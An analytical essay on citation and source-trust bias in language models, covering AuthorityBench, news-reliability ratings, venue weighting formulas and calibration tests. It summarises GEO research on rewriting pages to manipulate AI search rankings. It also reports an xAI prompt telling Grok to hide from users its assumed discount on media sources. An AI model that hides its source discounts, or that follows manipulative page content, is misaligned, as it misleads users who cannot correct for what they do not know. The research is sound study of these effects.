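*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests whether a citation changes how models handle a factual claim. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts based on claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Half the claims are true, half the citations refer to real publications, and the prompts cover all four combinations. Each claim also appears without a citation for comparison. The researchers ran three small models on the full set and four others on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts.

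Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation raised the error rate of all seven models, whether the citation was real or invented. The largest increases came from pairing invented citations with true claims:

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, invented citation | Errors on false claims, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
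| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

Invented citations raised errors on true claims in all seven models that Khurana and colleagues tested, though by under 5 points in three of them. They call true claims with invented citations the worst condition for every model, but that can't be right for Gemma 3 4B, which made far more errors on false claims even without a citation.

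The researchers describe the result as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority, but deferring to a citation should make a model more willing to accept a true claim. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest increases in errors on true claims, also made fewer errors on false claims when the citation was invented. This looks more like a general shift towards rejecting claims than like deference. An unfamiliar citation may have made these models doubt whatever came with it. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, so their results need another explanation.

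Some of the errors may also come from the grading. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, graded each response as correct or incorrect, given the right answer and details of the source. If a model replied that it couldn't find the cited paper, the grader had to decide whether this counted as denying the claim. Two researchers checked 1,500 responses and reported a kappa of 0.83, but it is unclear from the paper whether this measures their agreement with the grader or with each other.

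Error rates on true claims with invented citations were highest for general-knowledge claims, at 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These claims came from Wikipedia and had no journal citations of their own, so the researchers took the "real" citations from papers in the other three fields, which don't support the claims. The results for this set therefore compare a fake source with an irrelevant one, and can't show how models respond to a citation that supports the claim.

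Venue prestige made almost no difference to error rates. The researchers drew venues from 480 names in four prestige tiers. Error rates with invented citations varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, and no model showed a steady rise or fall. The format of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the riskiest formats in most models, while giving only an author and year usually did the least harm.

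### Why venue seems to matter in one test and not another

This null result is hard to reconcile with the recommendation experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, in which swapping credentials changed 39.2% of choices. Random variation probably accounts for about half of those changes, which reduces the conflict but leaves the rest unexplained.

Part of the answer may be how AuthorityBench measures errors. The reported rates for each tier seem to pool true and false claims, which could hide an effect of prestige. If a famous venue made a model 10 points more likely to accept any claim, the model's error rate might fall from 40% to 30% on true claims and rise from 20% to 30% on false ones, leaving the average at 30%. The null result therefore shows that prestigious citations don't make models less accurate overall, but they may still change which claims models accept.

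The experiments also differ in several other ways:

- **The task.** AuthorityBench is about facts, whereas Jinadu and colleagues asked for a recommendation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schuster and colleagues asked factual questions and still found that models favoured popular newspapers. However, their facts were fictional, so the models had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. The claims in AuthorityBench are mostly exam questions and statements from Wikipedia, which a model may be able to judge without a source.
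- **Rival options.** A small preference can decide between two papers that are otherwise close, but it rarely turns a confident "true" into "false". If a famous journal raises a model's belief in a claim from 80% to 85%, its answer stays the same. Llama 3.3 70B shows how much such answers can hide. On the reading questions, a mistaken expert shifted its log-odds by 2.98 against an opposing language model, a likelihood ratio of about 20, yet the four models together changed only about 7% of their answers. Rivals aren't essential, though, since a *Nature* publication also had a large effect in Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's experiment, where models gave scores instead of choosing.
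- **Salience.** A venue's name is easy to overlook in the middle of a sentence and harder to overlook in a list of credentials. The effect of citation format suggests that presentation matters, but it doesn't show that prestige matters more when it is prominent.
- **The size of the contrast.** Both experiments compared leading venues with obscure ones. But Jinadu and colleagues changed citation counts, h-indices and affiliations at the same time, while AuthorityBench varied prestige through the venue's name alone.

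The evidence rules out both the idea that models always ignore prestige on factual questions and the idea that prestige matters only when models choose between options. It doesn't show whether models respond to how noticeable credentials are or to how much they differ between sources, because listing more credentials increases both. Venue most likely has a modest effect on belief, which is visible when models choose between closely matched options but hidden in pooled error rates. To test this, researchers could show a model the same claim under two venue names, with and without a rival claim, and record the probability it assigns to the claim, separately for true and false claims.

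An assistant comparing the two pill-reminder trials has to choose between rival claims and may know nothing else about the app. These conditions are closer to those of the experiments in which sources mattered, so the null result for venue prestige gives little assurance that prestige won't influence the assistant's choice.

### How accurate models' opinions of news outlets are

If models rely on sources this much, it matters whether they can identify the reliable ones. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the models' answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership.

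The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they were worse at recognising reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Llama 4 Maverick was therefore at most 2.8 times as likely to give the verdict "unreliable" to an unreliable site as to a reliable one, which makes that verdict informative but far from conclusive.

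Models were also more likely to reject reliable right-leaning outlets than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so a model may penalise respectable outlets that use some of the same language. NewsGuard's ratings aren't a perfect measure of truth either, but the mismatch is a reason not to use a model's own opinions to rate sources.

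The models did almost as well with only a site's web address as when they saw its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so its ratings seem to rest mostly on what it learned about the outlets in training. Such ratings may be accurate for established outlets, but they will be useless for new sites and out of date for sites whose standards have changed.

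Ordinary readers may be no better than language models at judging sources. Fifty volunteers followed a structured procedure to assess Italian news sites, and their verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. AI agents that followed the same procedure identified all the unreliable sites but rejected most of the reliable ones. This comparison is weak because only 27 sites were common to both groups.

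### The same model name, different verdicts

Even a careful measurement may not describe the system that people use. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, 2026) asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the scientific reliability of a fringe claim from 0 to 100. The claim, based on work by the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter, is that migration damages a population by eroding its genetic continuity. It extends accepted ideas about altruism towards relatives to ethnic groups, an extension that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects.

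In November 2025, two fast versions of Grok, accessed through the developer interface, gave the claim average scores of 70 and 75. Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave it between 15 and 45, and two other versions of Grok gave it 24 and 30. All the models correctly rated a basic statement about natural selection near 100 and a false one about inheriting muscles built by exercise near 0, so the high scores weren't due to ignorance of basic biology.

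The scores also varied without explanation. In late October, Grok 4's website gave the same claim scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, with no announced version change, it consistently gave about 71. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the claim in all 15 attempts on its website but gave it a score of 25 every time through the developer interface. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, which is debatable because a low score with a reason would tell a user more.

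The comparison tested only one claim, and running the same prompt 20 times doesn't broaden it. The prompts named no source, so they measured judgments about science rather than trust in sources. PsyPost describes a separate study in which Grok's answers on contested topics resembled those of its competitors. The two results are compatible because most of the unusual scores came from the fast versions of Grok.

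The instability is still a problem for measuring source trust, because the same hidden changes could affect that trust. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the fringe claim an average score of 75 through the developer interface, but a model with the same name on the website gave it 0 in 13 of 15 attempts.

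## What a rule for calibrated source trust would say

Experiments show that models can overrate some sources and leave the influence of prestige out of their explanations. To correct this, developers need a rule for how much weight a source deserves. An assistant could ignore the venue, rank sources in fixed tiers, use the venue only until it has assessed the content, or weight the venue by its measured track record.

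### Four rules applied to the two trials

In the invented examples used earlier to explain screening off, 90% of the famous journal's trials are well designed, compared with half of the preprint server's. Well-designed trials reach true conclusions 77% of the time in the journal and 71% of the time on the server. If weak trials do so 48% of the time in the journal and 40% on the server, the overall rates are 74% for the journal and 56% for the server.

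The journal's name is then worth a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to an assistant that has read only the abstracts, and about 1.4 to one that has judged the design. Starting from even odds, the four rules give these probabilities that the pill-reminder app works:

| Rule | After the abstracts | After the full papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore venue | 50% | 24% |
| Fixed tiers | Believe the journal | Believe the journal |
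| Venue until content is assessed | 70% | 24% |
| Measured track record | 70% | 30% |

Ignoring the venue works fairly well once the assistant has read both papers, but before then it discards useful evidence. Its main advantage is that nobody can exploit the venue to sway the assistant's judgment.

Fixed tiers do worst here, because no amount of evidence from a lower tier can outweigh evidence from a higher one. Giving each tier a fixed bonus would be less rigid, but the bonus would be the same in psychology, where prestige seems to predict little, as in medicine, where it predicts something. It also wouldn't change once the assistant had read the paper.

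Relying on the venue only until the content has been assessed is a good rule of thumb, and it is exactly right for a machine-checked proof. It fails when the venue provides information about things no reader can inspect, such as whether the data are genuine. It also treats assessment as all or nothing, so an assistant that had skimmed the methods section would ignore the venue completely, even though skimming replaces only part of the information the venue provides.

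Weighting the venue by its track record avoids these mistakes. The practical problems are that most venues have hardly any record and that a record can go out of date.

### The track-record rule as a formula

The rule adds three terms:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{claim holds})}{P(\text{claim fails})} = b_{\text{field, design}} + c_{\text{content}} + v_{\text{venue}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the claim, where 0 means a 50% probability and each additional 0.69 doubles the odds. The base rate, *b*, reflects how often claims of this kind hold, such as positive results from randomised trials of health apps. The content term, *c*, covers what the assistant finds in the paper, including its sample size, the strength of its results and whether its code reproduces its numbers. The venue term, *v*, is the warranted venue weight, which is what the venue's record adds beyond the other two terms.

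In the pill-reminder case, the base rate is even odds, which is 0 in log odds. It counts only once because both papers are about the same claim. The small trial's positive result adds 1.79 and the large trial's negative result subtracts 2.94, for a total of −1.15, or a probability of 24%. The difference between the two venues adds 0.31, which raises the probability to 30%.

The venue term has to be estimated last because venues differ in what they publish. Comparing the raw figures of 74% and 56% would give the journal a venue term of 0.83, but much of that reflects the journal's larger share of well-designed trials. If the assistant then added 0.83 to the 71% that well-designed trials earn on the server, it would count good design twice and be 85% confident in a well-designed trial from the journal, when the correct figure is 77%.

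To avoid this, researchers can first predict from field, design and content how likely each claim is to hold, then check whether claims with the same prediction hold up more often in some venues than in others. This attributes to content any predictive power it shares with venue, so it may make the venue term slightly too small. Fitting all three terms together would correct that. But underestimating the venue term seems better than overestimating it, because an assistant can check a new paper's content but not its venue's judgment.

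The venue term also depends on how much the assistant has read. In this example, it is 0.83 for an assistant that has read only the abstracts and 0.31 for one that has judged the design, so a developer would need to estimate at least two versions of the term.

Simple addition breaks down when the evidence is very strong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the journal trial's data are worthless and a 15% chance that the preprint's are, and that worthless data would point either way equally often. The small trial's likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 4.3, the large trial's falls from 19 to 7.5, and the probability that the app works is 36% instead of 30%. Under these assumptions, a preprint's likelihood ratio could never exceed about 12, and a journal trial's could never exceed 39, however many patients were enrolled. Doubts about whether data are genuine should therefore limit how large the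 content term can be, which a fixed venue term can't do.

### Venues with thin records

If all five attempts to replicate a journal's findings succeed, its raw success rate is 100%, but its next finding might still fail to replicate. The usual solution is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards the average for the field.

About half of the papers in the SCORE replication programme held up, so a reasonable starting point for social science is a Beta(10, 10) distribution. This treats each venue as if it already had ten successes and ten failures:

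$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{10 + \text{successes}}{20 + \text{replications}}$$

Five successes in five replications move the estimate from 50% to 15/25, or 60%, though the venue's true replication rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 78%. A journal with 70 successes in 100 replications gets an estimate of 67%, so it ranks above the one with the perfect record.

The strength of the prior should depend on how much venues' true rates differ. Beta(10, 10) is appropriate if those rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the right prior is roughly Beta(50, 50), and five successes in five raise a venue's estimated rate only to 52%.

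SCORE tested only about three papers per journal. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, three successful replications would raise a journal's estimated replication rate from 50% to 57%, and three failures would lower it to 43%. Even the largest replication project in these fields therefore provides little evidence about any one journal, so most venue terms should be close to zero for now.

A venue's record should also be compared with the success rate that its papers' subjects and designs predict. If the predicted rate for the five replicated papers was 70%, the starting point should be Beta(14, 6). Five successes then raise the estimate to 76%, and the venue term is 0.31. If the same record were compared with a 50% average, the term would be 0.41.

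The record also depends on what counts as success. Lee notes that the success rate in the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project ranges from 36% to 68%, depending on the measure. That changes the odds by a factor of 3.8, more than any plausible difference between venues. If a small replication finds the same effect as the original but without statistical significance, one measure counts it as a failure and another as support for the claim. If an assistant is supposed to say how likely a claim is to be true, the measure that pools old and new data is closer to what it needs, though that measure is generous.

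Lee warns more generally about "inference by false ascent", in which people describe a measure built for one purpose in more abstract terms and then use it for other purposes. For example, people began describing the impact factor as a measure of "scientific impact" and then applied it to individual articles and authors. A venue term could be misused in the same way if universities began using it to decide whom to hire.

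### What developers tell their models

In their public statements, developers set goals for honesty and calibration more than they specify how much weight to give sources. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

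According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, while human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These values count against presenting the journal trial as conclusive, but they don't determine which trial the assistant should believe.

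OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an earlier revision, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how quickly an app "proven to work" will help them is relying on such a premise, and a model needs some way of weighing the two trials to detect it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases. An easy example for source trust would compare a medical journal with an anonymous forum post. The two trials would be a more useful example because the better evidence is in the less prestigious venue.

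Models also don't always follow written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance when OpenAI evaluated them against an earlier version of the Spec.

OpenAI's products also apply rules about sources. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that, since November 24, developers have been able to use healthcare configurations of OpenAI's models that search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Such an index in effect sorts sources into two tiers, included and excluded. If it left out preprints, an assistant that relied on it would never retrieve the 1,200-patient trial, however well it weighed the evidence it did retrieve.

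Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to a rule. It puts calibration ahead of "the positions of official scientific or government bodies" and says Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". This excludes a tier system with official bodies permanently on top. But a calibrated model would still agree with an official body as often as the body's record and the other evidence warranted, so this doesn't encourage contrarianism.

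Deciding what counts as a good reason is the hard part, and the constitution leaves it to Claude's judgment and to more specific guidelines. Anthropic cites advice on weighting search results of differing reliability as an example of what those guidelines might cover. It says it may publish some of the guidelines and use others mainly in training. Publishing the weights given to sources would let outsiders criticise them but would also help people game them.

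xAI began publishing the system prompts for its Grok models in 2025. The July 2025 instructions told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. They added that Grok needn't mention this assumption to users. This is a fixed tier turned upside down. It gives every outlet the same discount whatever its record, and bias is a poor guide to accuracy anyway, since a partisan newspaper can report a court ruling correctly. Keeping the assumption from users is harder to defend, because they can't correct for a discount they don't know about.

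### Wikipedia's source list

The best-known tier system in use is Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, which covers sources that its volunteer editors have repeatedly argued about. The main ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. A source is normally listed after at least two significant discussions, or after one formal request for comment on the site's noticeboard for reliable sources. The editor who closes a request is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. In 2017, editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, through such a request.

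The list avoids some faults of fixed tiers. It has separate entries for different parts of an outlet, so Fox News's political coverage has a lower rating than much of its other reporting. It flags old discussions as stale, and editors can reopen them. It also includes notes that context matters and that a source's absence from the list implies nothing about its reliability.

Critics object to who rates the sources and how. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, argued in 2025 that the list works as an ideological blacklist and called for its abolition. The Anti-Defamation League protested in 2024 when editors rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Such complaints are hard to settle because the ratings summarise arguments among editors, who may cite particular errors but seldom measure error rates. A right-leaning outlet with a low rating may have published more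 falsehoods, or may have attracted more hostile scrutiny. Fact-checking a sample of articles from each outlet would help distinguish these explanations.

The list is also meant for deciding what an encyclopedia may cite, which is different from estimating how likely a claim is to be true. Wikipedia's editors treat arXiv as generally unreliable, with an exception for papers by established experts. This policy is sensible for volunteers who can't referee a physics paper, but an assistant that turned "generally unreliable" into a low probability for every preprint would be making Lee's false ascent. For the pill-reminder app, a Wikipedia editor would probably cite neither trial, because editors following the site's guideline on medical sources prefer reviews of the evidence to individual studies, but a user who needs an answer today may not have a review to consult.

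### Signals that people learn to imitate

Any rule that rewards a signal gives people a reason to fake it. Suppose 60% of sound web pages cite primary sources and 20% of unsound ones do, so that citing them has a likelihood ratio of 3. If AI systems start to favour pages with such citations, and half of the unsound pages without them add some, then 60% of unsound pages will also cite primary sources, and the citations will no longer help distinguish sound pages from unsound ones.

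Early research suggested that this kind of imitation would work. *GEO*, a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, tested ways of rewriting web pages so that AI search engines would feature them more prominently. Adding citations, quotations and statistics worked best, raising a page's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing pages with keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, helped little or not at all.

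*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto et al., 2025) tested such methods on more kinds of task and let several competing pages use them at once. Most were largely ineffective, and some made a page do worse. Placing a page earlier in the material the model reads worked much better, and gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. These results are mildly reassuring about cosmetic changes to the text, but they shift the concern to the retrieval system, which chooses and orders the pages and which people have spent decades learning to manipulate.

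A signal holds up better if it costs much more to fake than to earn honestly:

- **Cheap to fake.** A confident tone, a list of references, a "peer reviewed" label and a name resembling a famous journal's cost almost nothing.
- **Harder to fake.** A trial registration from before the first patient enrolled has a date that the authors can't change later. It shows what they planned to measure, though not that they measured it honestly.
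- **Hardest to fake.** A forger would need help from other people to fake a replication by an unconnected team or pharmacy records held by a third party. A proof that passes a sound checker can't be faked at all, provided that its formal statement says what its author claims.

A long track record is also hard to build, but a journal might try to build one easily by publishing only safe, obvious findings. This fails if the rule compares the journal's record with the replication rate predicted from its findings' subjects and designs. If 95 of 100 findings replicate and 95 were predicted to, the journal's venue term is zero. It is harder to prevent someone from buying a respected journal or website and filling it with poor work, so recent results should count for more than old ones, and a change of ownership should weaken the record.

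### When to defer more

The formula produces more deference when time is short, without any special exception. If a child has swallowed a cleaning product, an assistant can't read the toxicology literature first. It has almost no evidence from the content itself, so it should rely almost entirely on the source, pass on the poison centre's advice and tell the parent to call.

High stakes raise the confidence an assistant needs before acting against a source, but they don't make the source more accurate. Suppose a user asks about exceeding the maximum dose on a packet of painkillers, and the assistant is 80% confident that the limit is too cautious for this person. If wrongly obeying the limit means an evening of pain and wrongly exceeding it does 50 times as much harm, the assistant should advise exceeding it only if it is more than 98% confident. At 80%, it should recommend the official dose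 without changing its estimate that the limit is probably too cautious.

When time allows, high stakes are also a reason to check more, which can lead to less deference. An assistant advising a hospital on whether to replace its nurses' phone calls with the pill-reminder app should rerun the preprint's analysis and look for a third trial. A patient who wants to try the free app alongside their usual routine has little to lose, so a 30% chance that it helps may be enough.

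Sometimes the official source partly makes the claim true. A tax authority that announces a filing deadline is setting the deadline as well as reporting it. An assistant should defer almost completely in such cases, and its remaining doubt should be about whether the page is genuine and current.

### What to tell the user

A user can't tell from a bare conclusion whether the assistant has checked a claim or taken it on trust. For any answer that matters, the assistant should say where the main evidence appeared, what it checked and what it had to take from others. In the pill-reminder case, it might say:

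> The app probably doesn't help; I think there's about a 30% chance that it does. A trial of 80 patients in a well-known journal found a benefit, but a preprint with 1,200 patients found none. I read both papers, reran the preprint's analysis and got the same numbers. I can't check whether either team recorded the pills accurately, so I gave the trial some credit for appearing in that journal. Without that credit, my estimate would be 24%.

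The last sentence may be the most useful, because a user who thinks the journal deserves no extra credit can use the lower figure. But the assistant can't get that figure reliably by introspection, because models' explanations tend to understate the influence of prestige. A safer method is to run the question again with the venues' names removed and report the difference. A model may still recognise a famous paper without the venue's name, so the comparison can understate how much the venue mattered.

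This kind of disclosure fits what Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution. Anthropic counts selective emphasis and misleading implicature as deception, and wants the reasoning Claude shows to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. An assistant that believed the trial because of the journal's name and then praised the trial's methods would violate both standards.

Saying too much about sources can be as unhelpful as saying too little. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol doesn't need to know which handbook the assistant trusted. An assistant should give more detail when the stakes are higher, when its sources disagree more, and when more of the answer rests on trust. If it has read only the abstracts, it should say so even in a one-line answer, because the user might otherwise assume it had read the full papers.

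## How to measure whether an AI system trusts sources too much or too little

A tester can measure how much a venue's name affects an assistant's judgment by asking the same question with and without the name. To judge whether that effect is too large or too small, the tester also needs to know how much weight the venue deserves.

### Why a flip rate isn't an error rate

When Jinadu and colleagues swapped the credentials of prestigious and obscure papers, 39.2% of the models' recommendations changed. Even a perfectly calibrated reader would change some recommendations if the venue's name carried information that the abstract lacked.

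Suppose a reader must pick which of two claims is more likely to replicate, and one venue's name should add 0.40 more to the log-odds than the other's. Swapping the names changes a calibrated reader's choice whenever the log-odds based on the abstracts alone differ by less than 0.40. If those differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the choice will change in 58% of pairs.

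Another reader gives the venue about 4.5 times the weight it deserves, but is tested on abstracts that differ much more, with a standard deviation of 3. Its flip rate is only 45%. This badly calibrated reader looks better because the papers in its test were easier to tell apart.

Flip rates are still useful for comparing models on the same pairs of papers. A higher rate then means a model reacts more to the venue or answers more randomly. But it can't show which model is closer to giving the venue the right weight.

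### Comparing the model's gap with the real one

A better test compares two gaps. Suppose otherwise similar claims replicate 55% of the time in one venue and 45% in another, and a model that sees the venue names gives these claims probabilities of 80% and 40%. In log-odds, the gaps are:

$$\text{real gap} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} - \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.40$$

$$\text{model's gap} = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 1.79$$

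The model gives the difference between the venues about 4.5 times the weight it should. Most of the error comes from overrating the better venue, since the model's estimate of 40% for the other venue is close to the true 45%.

A model can also trust venues too little. If similar claims replicate 75% of the time in one venue and 50% in another, the real gap is 1.10 in log-odds. A model that estimates 65% and 60% has a gap of 0.21, about a fifth of what it should be. Its flip rate would be low, so it might look unbiased.

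Reporting the difference between the gaps is safer than reporting their ratio. In psychology, the warranted weight is probably near zero, so dividing by it could make a trivial error look enormous.

The same test works on a single answer. In the pill-reminder case, the invented figures for the two venues justified a venue term of 0.31, which raised the assistant's probability from 24% to 30%. If the assistant says 24% with the venues hidden and 50% with them shown, it has given the venues a weight of 1.15, nearly four times the justified amount.

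The real gap is hard to measure. With 100 replications from each venue, the 95% interval around a gap of 0.40 would run from about −0.16 to 0.96. Showing reliably that the gap isn't zero would take nearly 400 per venue. But even 100 would be enough to show that a model with a gap of 1.79 trusts the better venue too much, so testers can catch large errors with far fewer replications than they would need to measure the right weight precisely.

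A study that finds no significant effect of venue doesn't show that an AI system should give venue no weight. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) tested 26 features of machine learning papers and found no significant relationship between publication venue and independent reproducibility (*p* = 0.342). Venue may have no effect, or it may have a modest one that the study was too small to detect.

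### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures a forecaster's overall accuracy. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Always saying 50% scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens.

The score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the task, which is greatest when half the claims replicate. Calibration error is how far the stated probabilities are from the observed rates. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't.

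Suppose the model that says 80% and 40% forecasts 100 claims from each of the two venues, of which 55 and 45 replicate:

- **Uncertainty.** Half of all the claims replicate, so this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **Resolution.** Each venue's replication rate is 0.05 from the overall rate, so this is 0.05² = 0.0025.
- **Calibration error.** The forecasts miss by 0.25 for one venue and 0.05 for the other, so this is the average of 0.25² and 0.05², or 0.0325.

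The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.0025 + 0.0325 = 0.28. The model ranks the venues correctly but scores worse than forecasting 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Forecasts of exactly 55% and 45% would have scored 0.2475, only slightly better than ignoring the venues. A Brier score can therefore reveal serious overtrust, but it barely changes when a model ignores a venue's modest signal, so a tester who cares about undertrust has to measure the gap directly.

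Some researchers use the average absolute difference instead of the squared one, but using the absolute difference rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 60% chance of replicating, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% has an expected absolute error of 0.40. Marcoci and colleagues reported a version of this measure for their forecasts of COVID-19 preprints.

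### Calibrated overall, wrong about preprints

Errors about different kinds of source can cancel out, as in the earlier example of an assistant that overrated journals and underrated preprints. An error about a rare kind of source is especially easy to miss. If 100 of 1,000 claims come from preprints and the rest from journal articles, an assistant's confidence can be 9 points too high for the preprint claims and 1 point too low for the journal claims, and the assistant will still look perfectly calibrated overall.

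Testers should check calibration separately for each kind of venue, though this takes a lot of data. If 51 of 100 preprint claims replicate, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61%, so even a 9-point gap between the system's average confidence and the replication rate could be chance.

Checking each group also doesn't show what caused an error. The assistant might overrate preprints because of the word "preprint", or because it misses methodological weaknesses common among them. Changing only the label shows how much of the error comes from the label.

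### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science ran the largest recent test of automated replication forecasts, a public competition with three rounds in 2025 and 2026. Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training, then scored each new claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). They could use language models or any other automated method. For each claim, they received the article's metadata, the result to be tested, and its effect size and *p*-value where available, and they could also read the full paper.

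| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth and bottom-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

In the first round, every team did better than random scores but worse than giving every claim a score of 50%. Claims replicated about half the time whatever score the teams gave them.

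In the second round, the median area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to a preprint about the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. AUC is the probability that a claim that replicated received a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Calibration also improved, though forecasts were still too extreme at both ends. Among claims that failed to replicate, scores were still centred around 50%, according to the Center for Open Science.

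One likely reason for the improvement is that teams could now train on the outcomes from the first round. Both rounds drew on the SCORE programme, so these outcomes were more similar than those of older projects to the ones teams had to predict.

In the third round, teams scored 46 claims from a different programme, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and 41 of these had completed replications. The Center for Open Science attributes the weaker results partly to lower resolution but probably more to worse calibration, especially among the claims with the highest scores. It suggests three reasons: teams may have expected the same replication rate as in earlier rounds, the claims came from a new source, and there were few of them.

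The first reason can explain only part of the decline. Adding 10 percentage points to every forecast in an otherwise calibrated set raises the Brier score by 0.01. That could move a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but it can't explain several relatively high scores in this round.

Chance could also have affected which teams passed. A calibrated model that gives every claim a probability of either 40% or 60% has an expected score of 0.24, but on 41 claims it would score worse than 0.25 about a quarter of the time. The replication rates of 61% and 29% are also uncertain because they draw on only about eight claims per team, a fifth of the 41, and every team scored the same 41.

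The table also slightly overstates how well teams did, because teams could submit up to three sets of scores and the table includes only each team's best. This probably explains why the preprint says "nearly all" models beat the baseline in the second round, while the center says all teams did.

The center had hoped for Brier scores consistently below 0.20. If half of claims replicate, a calibrated model that gives each claim either a 28% or a 72% chance of replicating would score about 0.20. The target is therefore demanding, but meeting it would still leave a lot of doubt about most claims.

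The Challenge didn't test source trust. Teams could use the journal's name, but the published results don't separate its contribution from that of the *p*-value or the text. The third round's claims also came from studies in six influential journals, according to Library Learning Space (2025), so they provide little evidence about obscure journals and none about preprints.

### How people and earlier AI systems did

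SCORE had earlier collected human forecasts for 3,000 social science papers. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compared two methods. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets that paid out according to replication results. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates, which the researchers combined.

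The researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets and the discussion groups both had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly, and the discussion groups 68%. The center's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* gives higher figures of 76% and 78%, but these are for each method's best-performing metric. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

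SCORE's machine forecasts were worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues built three AI systems, described in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026). The systems matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Their main task was to predict what human experts would say. A system trained this way can copy the experts' average opinion, and any unwarranted respect they have for famous journals, without learning which claims replicate.

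These studies don't show that people are better than machines at this task. The AUC of 0.76 comes from only 37 replications, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.60 to 0.92, a range that includes the 0.66 from the Challenge's second round. According to the preprint on the Challenge, the best models in that round matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

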